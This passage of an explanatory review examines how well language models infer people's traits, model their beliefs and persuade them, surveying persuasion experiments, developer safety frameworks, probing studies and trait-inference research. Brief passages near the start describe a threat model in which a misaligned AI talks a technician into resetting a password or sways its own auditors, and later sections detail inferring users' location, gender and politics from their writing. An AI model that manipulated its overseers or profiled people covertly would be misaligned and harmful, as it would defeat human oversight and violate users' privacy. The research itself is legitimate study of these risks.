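# How accurately language models trained on text model human minds, and whether persuasion depends on it

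## The question and the terms it needs

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer system trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word. Developers then usually train it further to hold conversations and follow instructions. Almost everything it has learned about people comes from what they have written. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots each week, some of them about politics, and researchers have started to measure how much those conversations change people's minds. This raises two questions that people often treat as one. How accurate is a language model's picture of the people it talks to? And does its ability to persuade them depend on that accuracy?

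### The dispute

Both questions come from an argument over whether language models could become dangerous agents. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions. Skeptics argue that an agent has to predict what its actions will do, and that this requires a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world works that supports predictions about new situations. Text describes doors, ladders and engines, but reading about a door doesn't let a system push it and find out that it opens the other way. Skeptics conclude that a system that learned from text will make mistakes when a physical situation differs from the descriptions, and that an agent that keeps making such mistakes cannot do much damage.

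The reply challenges an unstated premise, that the agent must handle the physical world itself, and leaves the claim about physics alone. An agent that can get people to act for it can rely on skills they already have. If a chatbot persuades a technician to reset a password, the technician already knows where the server is and how to log in. The system needs a model of a person, meaning whatever in it lets it predict what a human believes, wants or will do. Here, "language model" refers to the whole system, while a "model of a person" is something inside it. A system might learn to predict people from text far better than it learns mechanics, because people write down what they want and why they changed their minds.

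AI safety researchers worry that an AI system with misaligned objectives, meaning aims its developers did not intend, could sway the people whose job is to audit it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists this risk alongside the familiar fears of disinformation, scams and coercive campaigns against individuals.

Still, the reply depends on its claim about text. A system could read a million accounts of jealousy and learn how people write about it without being able to predict what a particular jealous man will do. In that case, the skeptic can make the same argument about minds that they originally made about doors.

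Targeted influence also takes several abilities, and a system may have some without the others, so a test of one is weak evidence about the rest. To persuade someone (the target), a persuader has to infer who they are, predict how similar people and the target in particular will respond, track the target's beliefs during the conversation, choose what to say, and learn from the reaction. Tracking beliefs uses what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute aims and beliefs, including false beliefs, to others and to predict their behavior from these.

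### Three answers the evidence could support

Perhaps the skeptic is right about people too, and language models have only a shallow model of people, which limits their ability to persuade. If so, they would predict people badly outside familiar cases, and their persuasive effects would be modest but would grow as their predictions improved.

Language models may instead already model people accurately enough for targeted influence. A system could work out from a few messages what matters to a person and what would persuade them. If so, experiments should find that personalization, which means adapting a message to information about its target, makes the same system much more persuasive on the same issue.

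It is also possible that persuasion depends little on an accurate model of the individual. A good pamphlet changes the minds of readers its author never met. If chatbots persuade in the same way, experiments should find sizable effects on strangers and only a small gain from personalization, however well the system predicts individuals.

The pamphlet view starts with evidence in its favor. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models argued 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. In some conditions the model received the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and party. This information added an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement across all the methods of personalizing, and no single method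 added more than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive.

Those numbers do not settle the matter, for two reasons. First, the most advanced systems in the experiments were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3, which date from spring 2025 or earlier. Second, a small gain from personalization has two possible explanations. Information about the target may be of little use to any persuader, or these systems may have had useful information and used it poorly. The second explanation is consistent with a shallow model of people, and if it is right, the gain could grow in better systems.

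The answer may also depend on what the persuader wants. Suppose an appeal works on one person in a hundred. Sent to a thousand people, it persuades about ten, which may be enough for a fraudster who does not care which ten they are. An election campaign is closer to this case, since any voter counts. But if the target is the one engineer who can grant access to a particular system, the appeal has only a 1% chance of working. An AI system trying to get past its auditor also has a specific target, so average effects over thousands of strangers are a poor guide to whether it will succeed.

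### People in general, groups and individuals

Knowledge of people can be about people in general, a group, or an individual, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating these as one thing. Suppose a persuader wants support for a new railway line. Knowing that most listeners find specific figures more convincing than slogans is knowledge of people in general. Knowing that commuters in the towns along the route tend to favor the line is knowledge of a group. Knowing that one of those commuters opposes it because the track would cut through her brother's farm is knowledge of an individual. A prediction based on her group would wrongly count her as a supporter, and more data about commuters would not correct the error.

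A persuader can do well with only the most general kind of model of human minds. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI persuaders, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had one standing instruction to persuade by providing information, though they could still adapt to what the other person typed. On average, they were more persuasive than tournament-selected amateurs and champion debaters. The researchers tested whether this lead varied with 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded, and only two made a reliable difference. The lead was larger among people who initially agreed less with the position (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, 3.7 at the 75th) and among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). Part of the first difference may arise because people who already agree have less room to increase their agreement.

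These findings are about groups, so a campaign could use them to decide where to send a chatbot, but not to predict which of two equally skeptical, equally uninformed voters will change her mind. A system could produce the whole pattern without representing either voter accurately.

Claims about groups are easily confused with claims about individuals. A language model that reproduces the results of a national opinion poll has shown knowledge of groups, but a headline may say that it can predict what "you" think. Similarly, a model that fails to predict one person's answers may still know a great deal about people in general, though the failure can look like proof that it does not understand people.

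### Reading the numbers

Most persuasion results are reported as a treatment effect, the average difference in an outcome between people randomly given an intervention and people not given it. Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 people to talk with a chatbot that argues for a policy and another 100 to a chat about cooking. Afterwards, everyone rates their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100. If the first group averages 58 and the second averages 50, the treatment effect is 8 percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on the scale. Because the assignment was random, the persuasive chat is the likely cause of the difference.

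But 8 is an average. Perhaps all hundred people moved by 8 points, or perhaps 40 of them moved by 20 and the other 60 did not move at all. We can't tell which from the experiment alone, because nobody can see how the same person would have answered without the chat. Relative figures also need care. In the 2025 experiments, the instruction to supply facts raised the effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also correctly describe this as 27% more persuasive, but the increase is only a little over two points.

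Studies that predict traits or survey answers often report a correlation instead, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the predicted scores rise and fall with the true ones. Say five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a test of sociability, and a language model guesses 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. The correlation is 0.8, and the guesses put eight of the ten possible pairs of people in the right order. Lower values are weaker than they sound. At a correlation of 0.3, if both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the guesses rank a random pair correctly about 60% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. A correlation also doesn't show whether the guesses are too high or too low overall. In the example, adding 10 to every guess would leave the correlation at 0.8, even though every guess would be far too high.

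The 2025 experiments found a correlation of 0.76 between persuasive effect and claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. This correlation is across persuasion strategies, not people, so it doesn't show whether the systems could tell one listener from another. Because there were so few strategies, the uncertainty interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

Average accuracy misleads most often. Suppose 85 of 100 people answer yes to a question. A system that predicts yes for everybody is right 85% of the time, but it is wrong about all 15 dissenters, who may be the only people worth talking to for a persuader. A system that gets 88 right improves on this by only 3 points, but that is a fifth of the 15 points that could be gained from knowing individuals. An accuracy figure for individuals therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for guessing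 the majority answer every time.

### How AI developers classify persuasion

The companies that build the most capable systems publish documents on the dangers they test for and what they will do if a system becomes too capable. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, treats persuasion differently in two of its documents.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but no longer tracks persuasion. To be tracked, a danger must have a plausible path to severe harm, be measurable, be severe, be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI states that persuasion does not fit the criteria but does not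 say which of them it fails. Two likely candidates are novelty, since propaganda is old, and measurability. Researchers can measure a shift in opinion quite well, as the experiments above show, but nobody has an accepted way to convert an eight-point shift in agreement into deaths or dollars.

OpenAI did not move persuasion to its secondary list of research categories either. It relies instead on its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal, and the commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to it more firmly than to the other changes. Part of the old concern remains in the research category for long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.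 That category explicitly includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information, as in the case of the technician and the password.

OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May to explain how it meets Californian and European legal requirements. The framework names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The definition covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The document sets out tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI, but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing beforehand.

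Both arrangements may change. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no new version appears to have followed. OpenAI has already revised the Model Spec, which partly governs persuasion, in an update dated 29 October. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the revision makes human agency one of five core values and calls for models to help users make their own decisions. OpenAI conceded that its current models do not yet fully behave that way.

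Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, still lists harmful manipulation as a critical capability level, a point at which a system could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company acts. A system reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google marks the level as exploratory and recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a system, arguing that the harm would unfold slowly and that society has its own defenses.

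Google's threshold depends on changes in people's beliefs and behavior. A chatbot could cross it without understanding the people it persuades, for example by giving strangers a large number of facts. Google DeepMind (2026) described a testing method in March that also measures these changes. It records participants' attitudes, randomly assigns them to a comparison without AI or to one of two AI conditions, and then measures their attitudes and behavior again. The system is explicitly instructed to steer participants in only one of the AI conditions. The method estimates a treatment effect, so it can detect a persuasive system without determining whether the system models anyone accurately.

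## What text can teach a model about people

Text is a direct sample of human behavior, because somebody chose the words. By contrast, it gives a language model only secondhand information about physical objects such as doors.

### Why the next word depends on the writer

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that training a model to predict text favors internal representations of the writer, even though nobody tells the model who wrote what. A writer has beliefs about how things are and desires about how they should be. From these the writer forms an intention to tell a particular reader something, and picks words to suit. The training text contains only the words, but the writer's beliefs, aims and intended reader all affect which word comes next. A model that can infer them from the earlier words will therefore predict better than one that can't, and training rewards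 better prediction.

Suppose a newspaper receives letters about a plan to close the main street to cars. Half come from shopkeepers who believe their customers arrive by car, and half from residents who believe traffic keeps shoppers away. After the words "Closing the street will", the shopkeepers write "ruin" nine times in ten and "revive" the other time, while the residents do the reverse. A system with no clue to who wrote a letter can do no better than give each word a 50% chance.

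Suppose the letter has already mentioned parking, as 60% of the shopkeepers' letters and 20% of the residents' letters do. The two groups are equally large, so the chance that a shopkeeper wrote this letter is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. The chance of "ruin" becomes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. Word choice also depends on the writer's aims and audience. The same shopkeeper, asking her bank for a loan to refit the shop, might well write "revive" without having changed her mind.

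Andreas tried a version of this by training a small network on 10,000 artificial documents, each a string of ten statements by one author. Some authors accepted one set of claims, some accepted another, and some accepted both, including claims that contradicted each other. The documents weren't labeled by author type, but halfway through a new document, a simple classifier could identify the type from the network's internal state 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network in the average state for one type, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

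Models trained on real text give messier results. Andreas asked a GPT-3 model from 2022 to continue a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum. When Pat was a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat expect the ball to land first and added that this was incorrect, so it kept Pat's belief separate from the facts. But the same model also wrote a narrator with a contradictory past, who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died but whose mother always made it for them as a child.

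The argument has a gap, however, because training favors a representation of the writer only as far as it helps predict the words. A system could predict "ruin" from "parking" by associating the two words directly, without representing anybody's beliefs. And if the shopkeeper never writes about voting, the system gains nothing by predicting how she will vote.

It also applies most directly to systems that only predict text. Chatbots are trained further, and *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained this way predict text consistently worse than the models they came from. Some of what a system learned about writers may be lost or harder to access after this training.

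### Reading a model's internal state

Researchers can check whether a language model represents its user by examining its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. They use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact, such as the user's age, from these numbers. Researchers train it on texts for which they know the answer. The probe learns a weight for each number, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total into a probability. If it does well on new texts, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple formula can extract.

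In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, a small open chatbot. They lacked real conversations with known user traits, so they had language models play the users. On new simulated conversations, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. The test is lenient because a model told to play a poor user will probably supply the cues that another model associates with poverty.

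The team then showed the readings to 19 real users as they chatted. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 users had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so answering "adult woman with a college education" every time would have been right at least 82% of the time. The probes were given no information about who would take part, so 78% still means that they detected something from a few messages, but it doesn't show that the system could tell these users apart.

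A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used what the probes found, Chen and colleagues pushed the activations toward one trait or its opposite and asked 30 questions per trait. GPT-4, as judge, matched the answers to the traits in 93% to 100% of cases. In one example, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights. One man in the user study kept getting suggestions for dresses. The display showed him as a woman, which was wrong but explained the suggestions.

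Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of what a character in a story believes, which are closer to theory of mind than representations of the user's traits. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The statement "the milk pitcher contains almond milk" is true in both, but Noor believes it only if she saw the swap.

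The researchers probed the attention heads of Mistral-7B, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They could tell from many heads whether the statement was true. Most heads were no better than chance for telling whether Noor believed it, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Pushing the activations toward "the character believes it, but it is false" raised the model's score on questions about false beliefs from 33% to 66%. It also lowered the score on true beliefs from 95% to 85%, so it partly replaced one kind of error with another. A push in a random direction left the false-belief score at 33%. Mistral-7B therefore had some usable information about Noor's belief that it mostly failed to apply. Mistral-7B was a small model even then, and behavioral tests are a better guide to how well newer models track beliefs.

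### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

A successful probe doesn't show that the pieces of information in a network fit together. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that they can fit together very badly. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, without a map. A network trained on shortest routes passed the usual tests of whether it had learned the city: it found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from its activations 91% of the time.

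But two routes to the same corner should allow the same onward journeys. The network scored 0.10 on a test of this, where a true map scores 1. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones to simulate detours, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With half the turns replaced, it fell to zero. For a network trained on random routes instead of shortest ones, 97% of routes were still valid with half the turns replaced, although the map that the researchers reconstructed from its directions contained impossible streets.

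*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, tested a network trained on simulated planetary orbits. The network predicted positions almost perfectly. But when the team trained it further to output the force on each planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. Networks trained on the board game Othello were asked to reconstruct the board. They often got it wrong but produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. They had kept enough information about the position to predict the next move. If the same happens with people, the model won't distinguish between two writers who write alike but act differently.

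Later work on the planetary failure was more encouraging. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced it partly to the earlier team's division of space into 7,000 bins per coordinate, which gave the network no information about which bins were neighbors. Liu's team used continuous coordinates, added noise during training and varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, probes found the shape of the orbit almost perfectly and the gravitational force less well. With only two, they found the force almost perfectly. The training setup therefore determined which physics the network learned. The version that represented orbits as curves was also better at long-range prediction, so accurate forecasts don't reveal which kind of model produced them. Liu's team could also check its networks against a known law, but nobody has a comparable equation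 that describes people.

Those networks learned from one kind of data, not from general text. Vafa's 2025 paper includes only a small test of large language models. o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given ten of the forces in an orbit and mostly failed to predict the rest, but the researchers hadn't told them that the numbers were forces.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave newer systems a harder task. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to work out the laws of invented worlds from everyday descriptions and then make predictions. They passed all the required steps in 6 of 15 runs in each of two worlds, one where force equals mass times velocity and one with Aristotle's physics, but in none of 15 runs in a world with four sets of unfamiliar laws. In that last world they almost always got the direction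 of a change right, but they often got its size wrong by reverting to real physics. Other language models did most of the grading, and Zhang found that their reliability varied between worlds, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

The skeptic's claim about physics is therefore weaker than it was, but it still has some support. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes text-only systems as still fragile on tasks that need physical understanding, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes that training on images as well gives systems more direct information about space and movement. Models still struggle with unfamiliar situations, which also arise with people. Someone who reacts differently from most people who have written similar things presents a model with the same kind of problem as a detour.

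### What people leave out of their writing

One argument that language models understand people only shallowly is that training rewards them for predicting what people write, and what people do enters the data only if somebody writes it down. On a forum where smokers announce that they are quitting, for example, those who succeed might come back to say so, while many who relapse might just stop posting. A model trained on the forum would learn how people talk about quitting but overestimate how often they succeed. Court reports, biographies and medical studies do record what people do, but only what someone decided was worth recording.

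Knowledge from text seems to cover some parts of life much better than others. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) gave open language models descriptions of people from a long-running American household survey, including their age, job, schooling and family. They then measured how many people's records an ordinary statistical algorithm would need to predict as well as the language model. The algorithm would need about 600 records to match the model on home ownership but only about 20 on hourly wages, so the model's knowledge was worth very little for predicting wages. The study did not test whether gaps in text cause the difference, and the outcomes were self-reported. Still, the result counts against any general claim that language models have learned from text how people live.

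Some people also write far more than others. In the newspaper example, the system learns the mix of views among letter writers. If night-shift workers never write in, it has no model of them, even if many live in the town. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, warns that simulated respondents (language models answering surveys in place of people) may fail for marginalized communities and populations poorly represented online.

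With little information about a person, a system may rely on a stereotype. The chatbot that withheld direct flights from a supposedly poor user did roughly this. A stereotype may fit a group's average, but it misses exceptions such as the commuter who opposes the railway. Researchers can use digital twins, simulated respondents each built from one real person's answers, to measure how often this happens. The probing evidence can't rule out stereotyping, because a probe that sorts users into three levels of education would work just as well if the system had no other information about them.

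The best reply is that much influence takes place in text. A chatbot arguing with someone needs to predict what they will type next, not how they walk or what they eat. That is much closer to what its training rewarded, and its training data include many arguments along with the replies they drew. A model can also help influence people without writing anything. Bickley discusses a study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, which tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. He points out that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most damaging ones from existing posts.

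This reply is strongest for what people say in a conversation and weaker for what they do afterward. A technician who types that he will reset the password may phone his manager instead, and a voter who says she agrees with a policy may stay home on election day. The training text contains many statements like these, but it often doesn't record what the person did next.

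## Inferring a person's traits from their writing

Someone who wants to influence a particular person usually starts by working out that person's traits. A language model can try to infer these traits from forum posts, status updates or messages to a chatbot. (Predicting personality from Facebook likes, an older method, and predicting someone's survey answers from their earlier ones are separate tasks.) The model's guesses may be categories, such as country, sex or party, or scores, such as how outgoing someone is. A persuader can then use them to choose a message. For example, in an experiment on a Reddit debate forum, University of Zurich researchers gave some of their chatbots attributes inferred from people's posts.

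### How researchers score the guesses

For traits that fall into categories, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of guesses that are right. It means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common category.

Many studies report an F1 score instead, which penalizes a system for neglecting a category. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had a language model guess the gender of ChatGPT users. When it guessed "woman", it was right 76% of the time, but it identified only 50% of the women. F1 is an average of these two figures that falls closer to the lower one, here 0.61 out of 1. Researchers then average the F1 scores across categories.

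When a trait is scored on a scale, researchers measure accuracy by either the correlation between guesses and true scores or the average error, which is how far guesses miss on average, in either direction. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other, which matters a great deal for personality.

### Age, location and politics

The best-known test is *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which used nine language models to infer up to eight facts about each of 520 Reddit users from a total of 5,814 comments. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was correct 95.2% of the time. It was right about sex in 98% of cases, location in 86%, age in 78% (counting guesses within five years as correct when the true age was a single number) and income in 63%. Llama-2 7B, a much smaller model, was correct 51% of the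 time overall.

GPT-4 can infer where a writer lives from slight clues. In an invented comment modeled on real ones, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this maneuver. GPT-4 still identified 55% of the locations in the real comments after a commercial tool had removed place names and other identifying details.

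However, the 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers who had found a clue, not how often it would be right about an arbitrary Reddit user. The team didn't know the facts about these users, so its members inferred them from the posts, with the help of forum names and search engines that GPT-4 didn't have. They kept only the labels they were fairly sure of. Eight facts about 520 people would make 4,160 labels, but the final test had 1,066, about a quarter of that, and only 40 were for income.

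Zaman and Garimella's test avoids both problems, because 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their ChatGPT histories and reported their own age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which users openly stated their age, gender, religion or similar traits, then used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to guess users' traits from the rest. They compared it with always guessing the most common category and with an ordinary statistical classifier trained for the task.

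| F1 score | Most common category | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The result for country is impressive, although the filter left the language of the messages intact, and Portuguese strongly suggests Brazil. The result for gender is less impressive, because the model was right about roughly 76% of users, and guessing that every user was a man would have been right about 66%. For age, the model barely improved on the ordinary classifier and didn't correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

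The model's mistakes also followed a pattern. It labeled 165 of the 360 women as men, and it got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani users, often placing them in the United States or Britain. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's explanations and found that it tended to treat technical topics as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner and fluent English as a sign of an American. These explanations may not describe how the model reached its answers, but they are consistent with its errors. The model would probably have misidentified both the gender and the country of a female engineer in Lahore.

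Models' accuracy at inferring politics falls somewhere in between. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o and a small Llama model whether people were Republicans or Democrats. Random guessing would score about 0.5. From a single text, GPT-4o scored 0.65 on Debate.org, a debating site, and 0.62 on Reddit. When the team combined GPT-4o's most confident guesses about each person, using only texts on nonpolitical subjects, the scores rose to 0.69 and 0.80. Posts about religion, science and health revealed more about a person's politics than posts about sports or music.

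The higher Reddit score probably overstates how accurately party could be inferred for ordinary voters. The team chose Reddit users whose comments were popular in a Republican or Democratic forum, so it was classifying committed partisans, and neither sample included independents. In a subgroup of 212 Indian users in Zaman and Garimella's study, the F1 score was only 0.52 for voting preference, against 0.78 for education. These scores aren't strictly comparable because the questions have different answer options, but party does seem hard to infer when users aren't selected for their partisanship.

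### Personality scores

Most personality research uses the Big Five, which describes people by their openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and low mood). People rate statements about themselves in a questionnaire, and researchers average their answers into a score for each trait, often from 1 to 5.

Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. The models rated each person on the traits the questionnaire measured, without any training for the task. The average correlation with the questionnaire scores was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. For GPT-4, it ranged from 0.26 for conscientiousness to 0.33 for openness. With correlations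 of this size, the ratings put only about 60% of pairs of people in the same order as the questionnaire scores.

People aren't much better at this than GPT-4. Facebook friends of 68 of the users had rated them on a ten-item questionnaire, and these ratings had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' own. The comparison is rough, because the sample is small and so short a questionnaire is a crude measure. Specially trained statistical models had reached 0.37 on similar data, so GPT-4 missed some of the relevant information in the posts.

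Newer results are mixed. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) report the most favorable one in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They had seven commercial models score people's personalities from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-ratings about as well as, or better than, ratings by people who know the person usually do, and also predicted daily behavior and mental health. Averaging the seven models' scores worked best. But participants were recording their thoughts and days for researchers, which probably reveals more about them than asking for help with a spreadsheet would.

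*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compared several methods on a large set of open-ended answers, and language models without special training did worst.

Chat histories are closer to what a persuasive chatbot would have. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained a model on more than 62,000 chats from 668 American and British ChatGPT users. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the model predicted traits with up to 60% accuracy. How good that is depends on how many levels the model chose between, since guessing is right half the time with two equally common levels but only a third of the time with three.

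A persuader would also want to know which guesses to trust. GPT-4o's confidence was a useful guide when it guessed people's politics. Its F1 score was around 0.5 on the texts where its confidence was lowest and above 0.8 on those where it was highest. For personality, *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites an earlier test in which ChatGPT-4's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

### When a small error means nothing

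Suppose ten people take an extraversion test scored from 1 to 5. One scores 2, two score 3, four score 3.5, two score 4 and one scores 5, so the average is 3.5. Someone who has never met them guesses 3.5 for everybody. The guess is exactly right for four people, half a point off for four and 1.5 points off for two. The guesser knows nothing about any of the ten, yet the average error is only 0.5, which looks good on a five-point scale. The guess is furthest off for the shyest person and the most outgoing one, for whom a tailored message would presumably differ most from a standard one.

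Guessing 3.5 for everyone gives a smaller average error than guessing exactly 0.7 too high for each person, even though the second method ranks all ten people perfectly. It also beats picking one of the ten scores at random for each person, which misses by 0.78 on average.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in real predictions. They gave GPT-4 and three small open models the posts of 125 Facebook users and had each model fill in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as each user. They also had the models fill it in without seeing any posts.

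GPT-4's average error on openness was 0.50 when it had the person's posts and answered one item at a time, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large population. Without the posts, its error was 0.58, so most of the improvement over random scores did not come from the posts. Gemma, one of the small models, did slightly better without the posts (0.47) than with them (0.49). The posts helped more in some other cases, but not consistently.

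GPT-4's 0.50 was also an average of very uneven errors, about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest openness and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. The sample was unusually open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that tended to give high scores would do well on average but badly on the less open users.

The random draw is a weak baseline, as in the example with ten people. Di Cursi and colleagues also tried giving everyone the population average, but used the random draw as their main comparison. If the openness scores in their sample roughly follow a bell curve, giving everyone the sample's own average would produce an error of about 0.5, the same as GPT-4's error when it read the posts.

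This result is compatible with that of Peters and Matz, who found a real correlation with the same version of the technology. With a correlation of 0.31, even perfectly adjusted guesses would have a typical error √(1 − 0.31²), or about 0.95, times that of guessing the average for everyone. That 5% reduction would be hard to see in a sample of 125. Di Cursi and colleagues chose not to report correlations, arguing that they can look misleadingly low when scores bunch together, so their study could easily miss a weak ability to rank people. It does show that a low average error is not evidence of that ability.

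They also ran an easier test, giving the models each person's actual trait scores instead of posts. GPT-4 used the scores to give questionnaire answers that fit the person's extraversion and neuroticism, even when those scores were very high or low. It was less consistent on the other traits, and the small models often gave answers closer to the average. So a system can have correct information about someone and still fail to work out how that person would respond, which a persuader needs to know. None of these models is recent, and the researchers note that newer ones may do better.

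### Why facts are easier, and what more text adds

Conscientiousness is harder to infer from someone's writing than where they live, which a single phrase can settle. It is a tendency across many situations, and a missed deadline may only mean a bad week. A guess about personality is also harder to check than a guess about someone's country, which is on record, because personality scores are people's opinions of themselves, and even their friends only partly share them. None of the tests above covers motives, such as why someone opposes a railway line, and there is no standard questionnaire score to check such a guess against.

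Still, the gap is smaller than comparing 85.5% with a correlation of 0.31 suggests, because Staab and colleagues scored only facts that the posts revealed, whereas Peters and Matz scored every user on every trait. Facts can also be hard to infer when people rarely write about them or the clues are ambiguous. Income was GPT-4's weakest category on Reddit and among the hardest to infer from the Indian chat histories, which fits the earlier finding that language models have little information about people's wages.

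More text helps, but often less than one might expect. In Zaman and Garimella's study, the model's correct answers typically stopped changing within the first 5% of a user's chat history for gender and country, but only after 70% for age. Peters and Matz found that 20 status updates gave much of the accuracy that 200 did. More text helped more with politics. On nonpolitical Reddit posts, combining GPT-4o's most confident guesses raised its score from 0.61 to 0.80. Di Cursi and colleagues saw no steady improvement in GPT-4's personality scores as they added text, but they tracked only the six longest sets of posts.

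A chatbot can also get more text by talking to its target. For ethical reasons, Staab and colleagues simulated this, using GPT-4 as both the chatbot and the users. The chatbot tried to learn the users' location, age and sex, which they had instructions not to reveal. It was right 59% of the time overall and 68% of the time on sex, where random guessing would be right about half the time.

Extra text can supply a decisive clue and average out passing moods, but it can't correct for a lasting difference between how someone writes and how they behave. A man who is lively online but quiet in company will look outgoing after 20 posts, and reading 200 will make that wrong conclusion seem more certain.

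## Predicting how groups answer surveys and respond to experiments

A persuader that has guessed someone's age, country and party can ask how people like that usually respond. A language model can predict a group's responses without knowing any of its members, and researchers can check the predictions against real people. Surveys measure what a group thinks now, and experiments measure how much a message changes it. Persuaders mostly care about the change, which a model can predict fairly well even when it predicts opinions poorly.

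### Simulated survey answers

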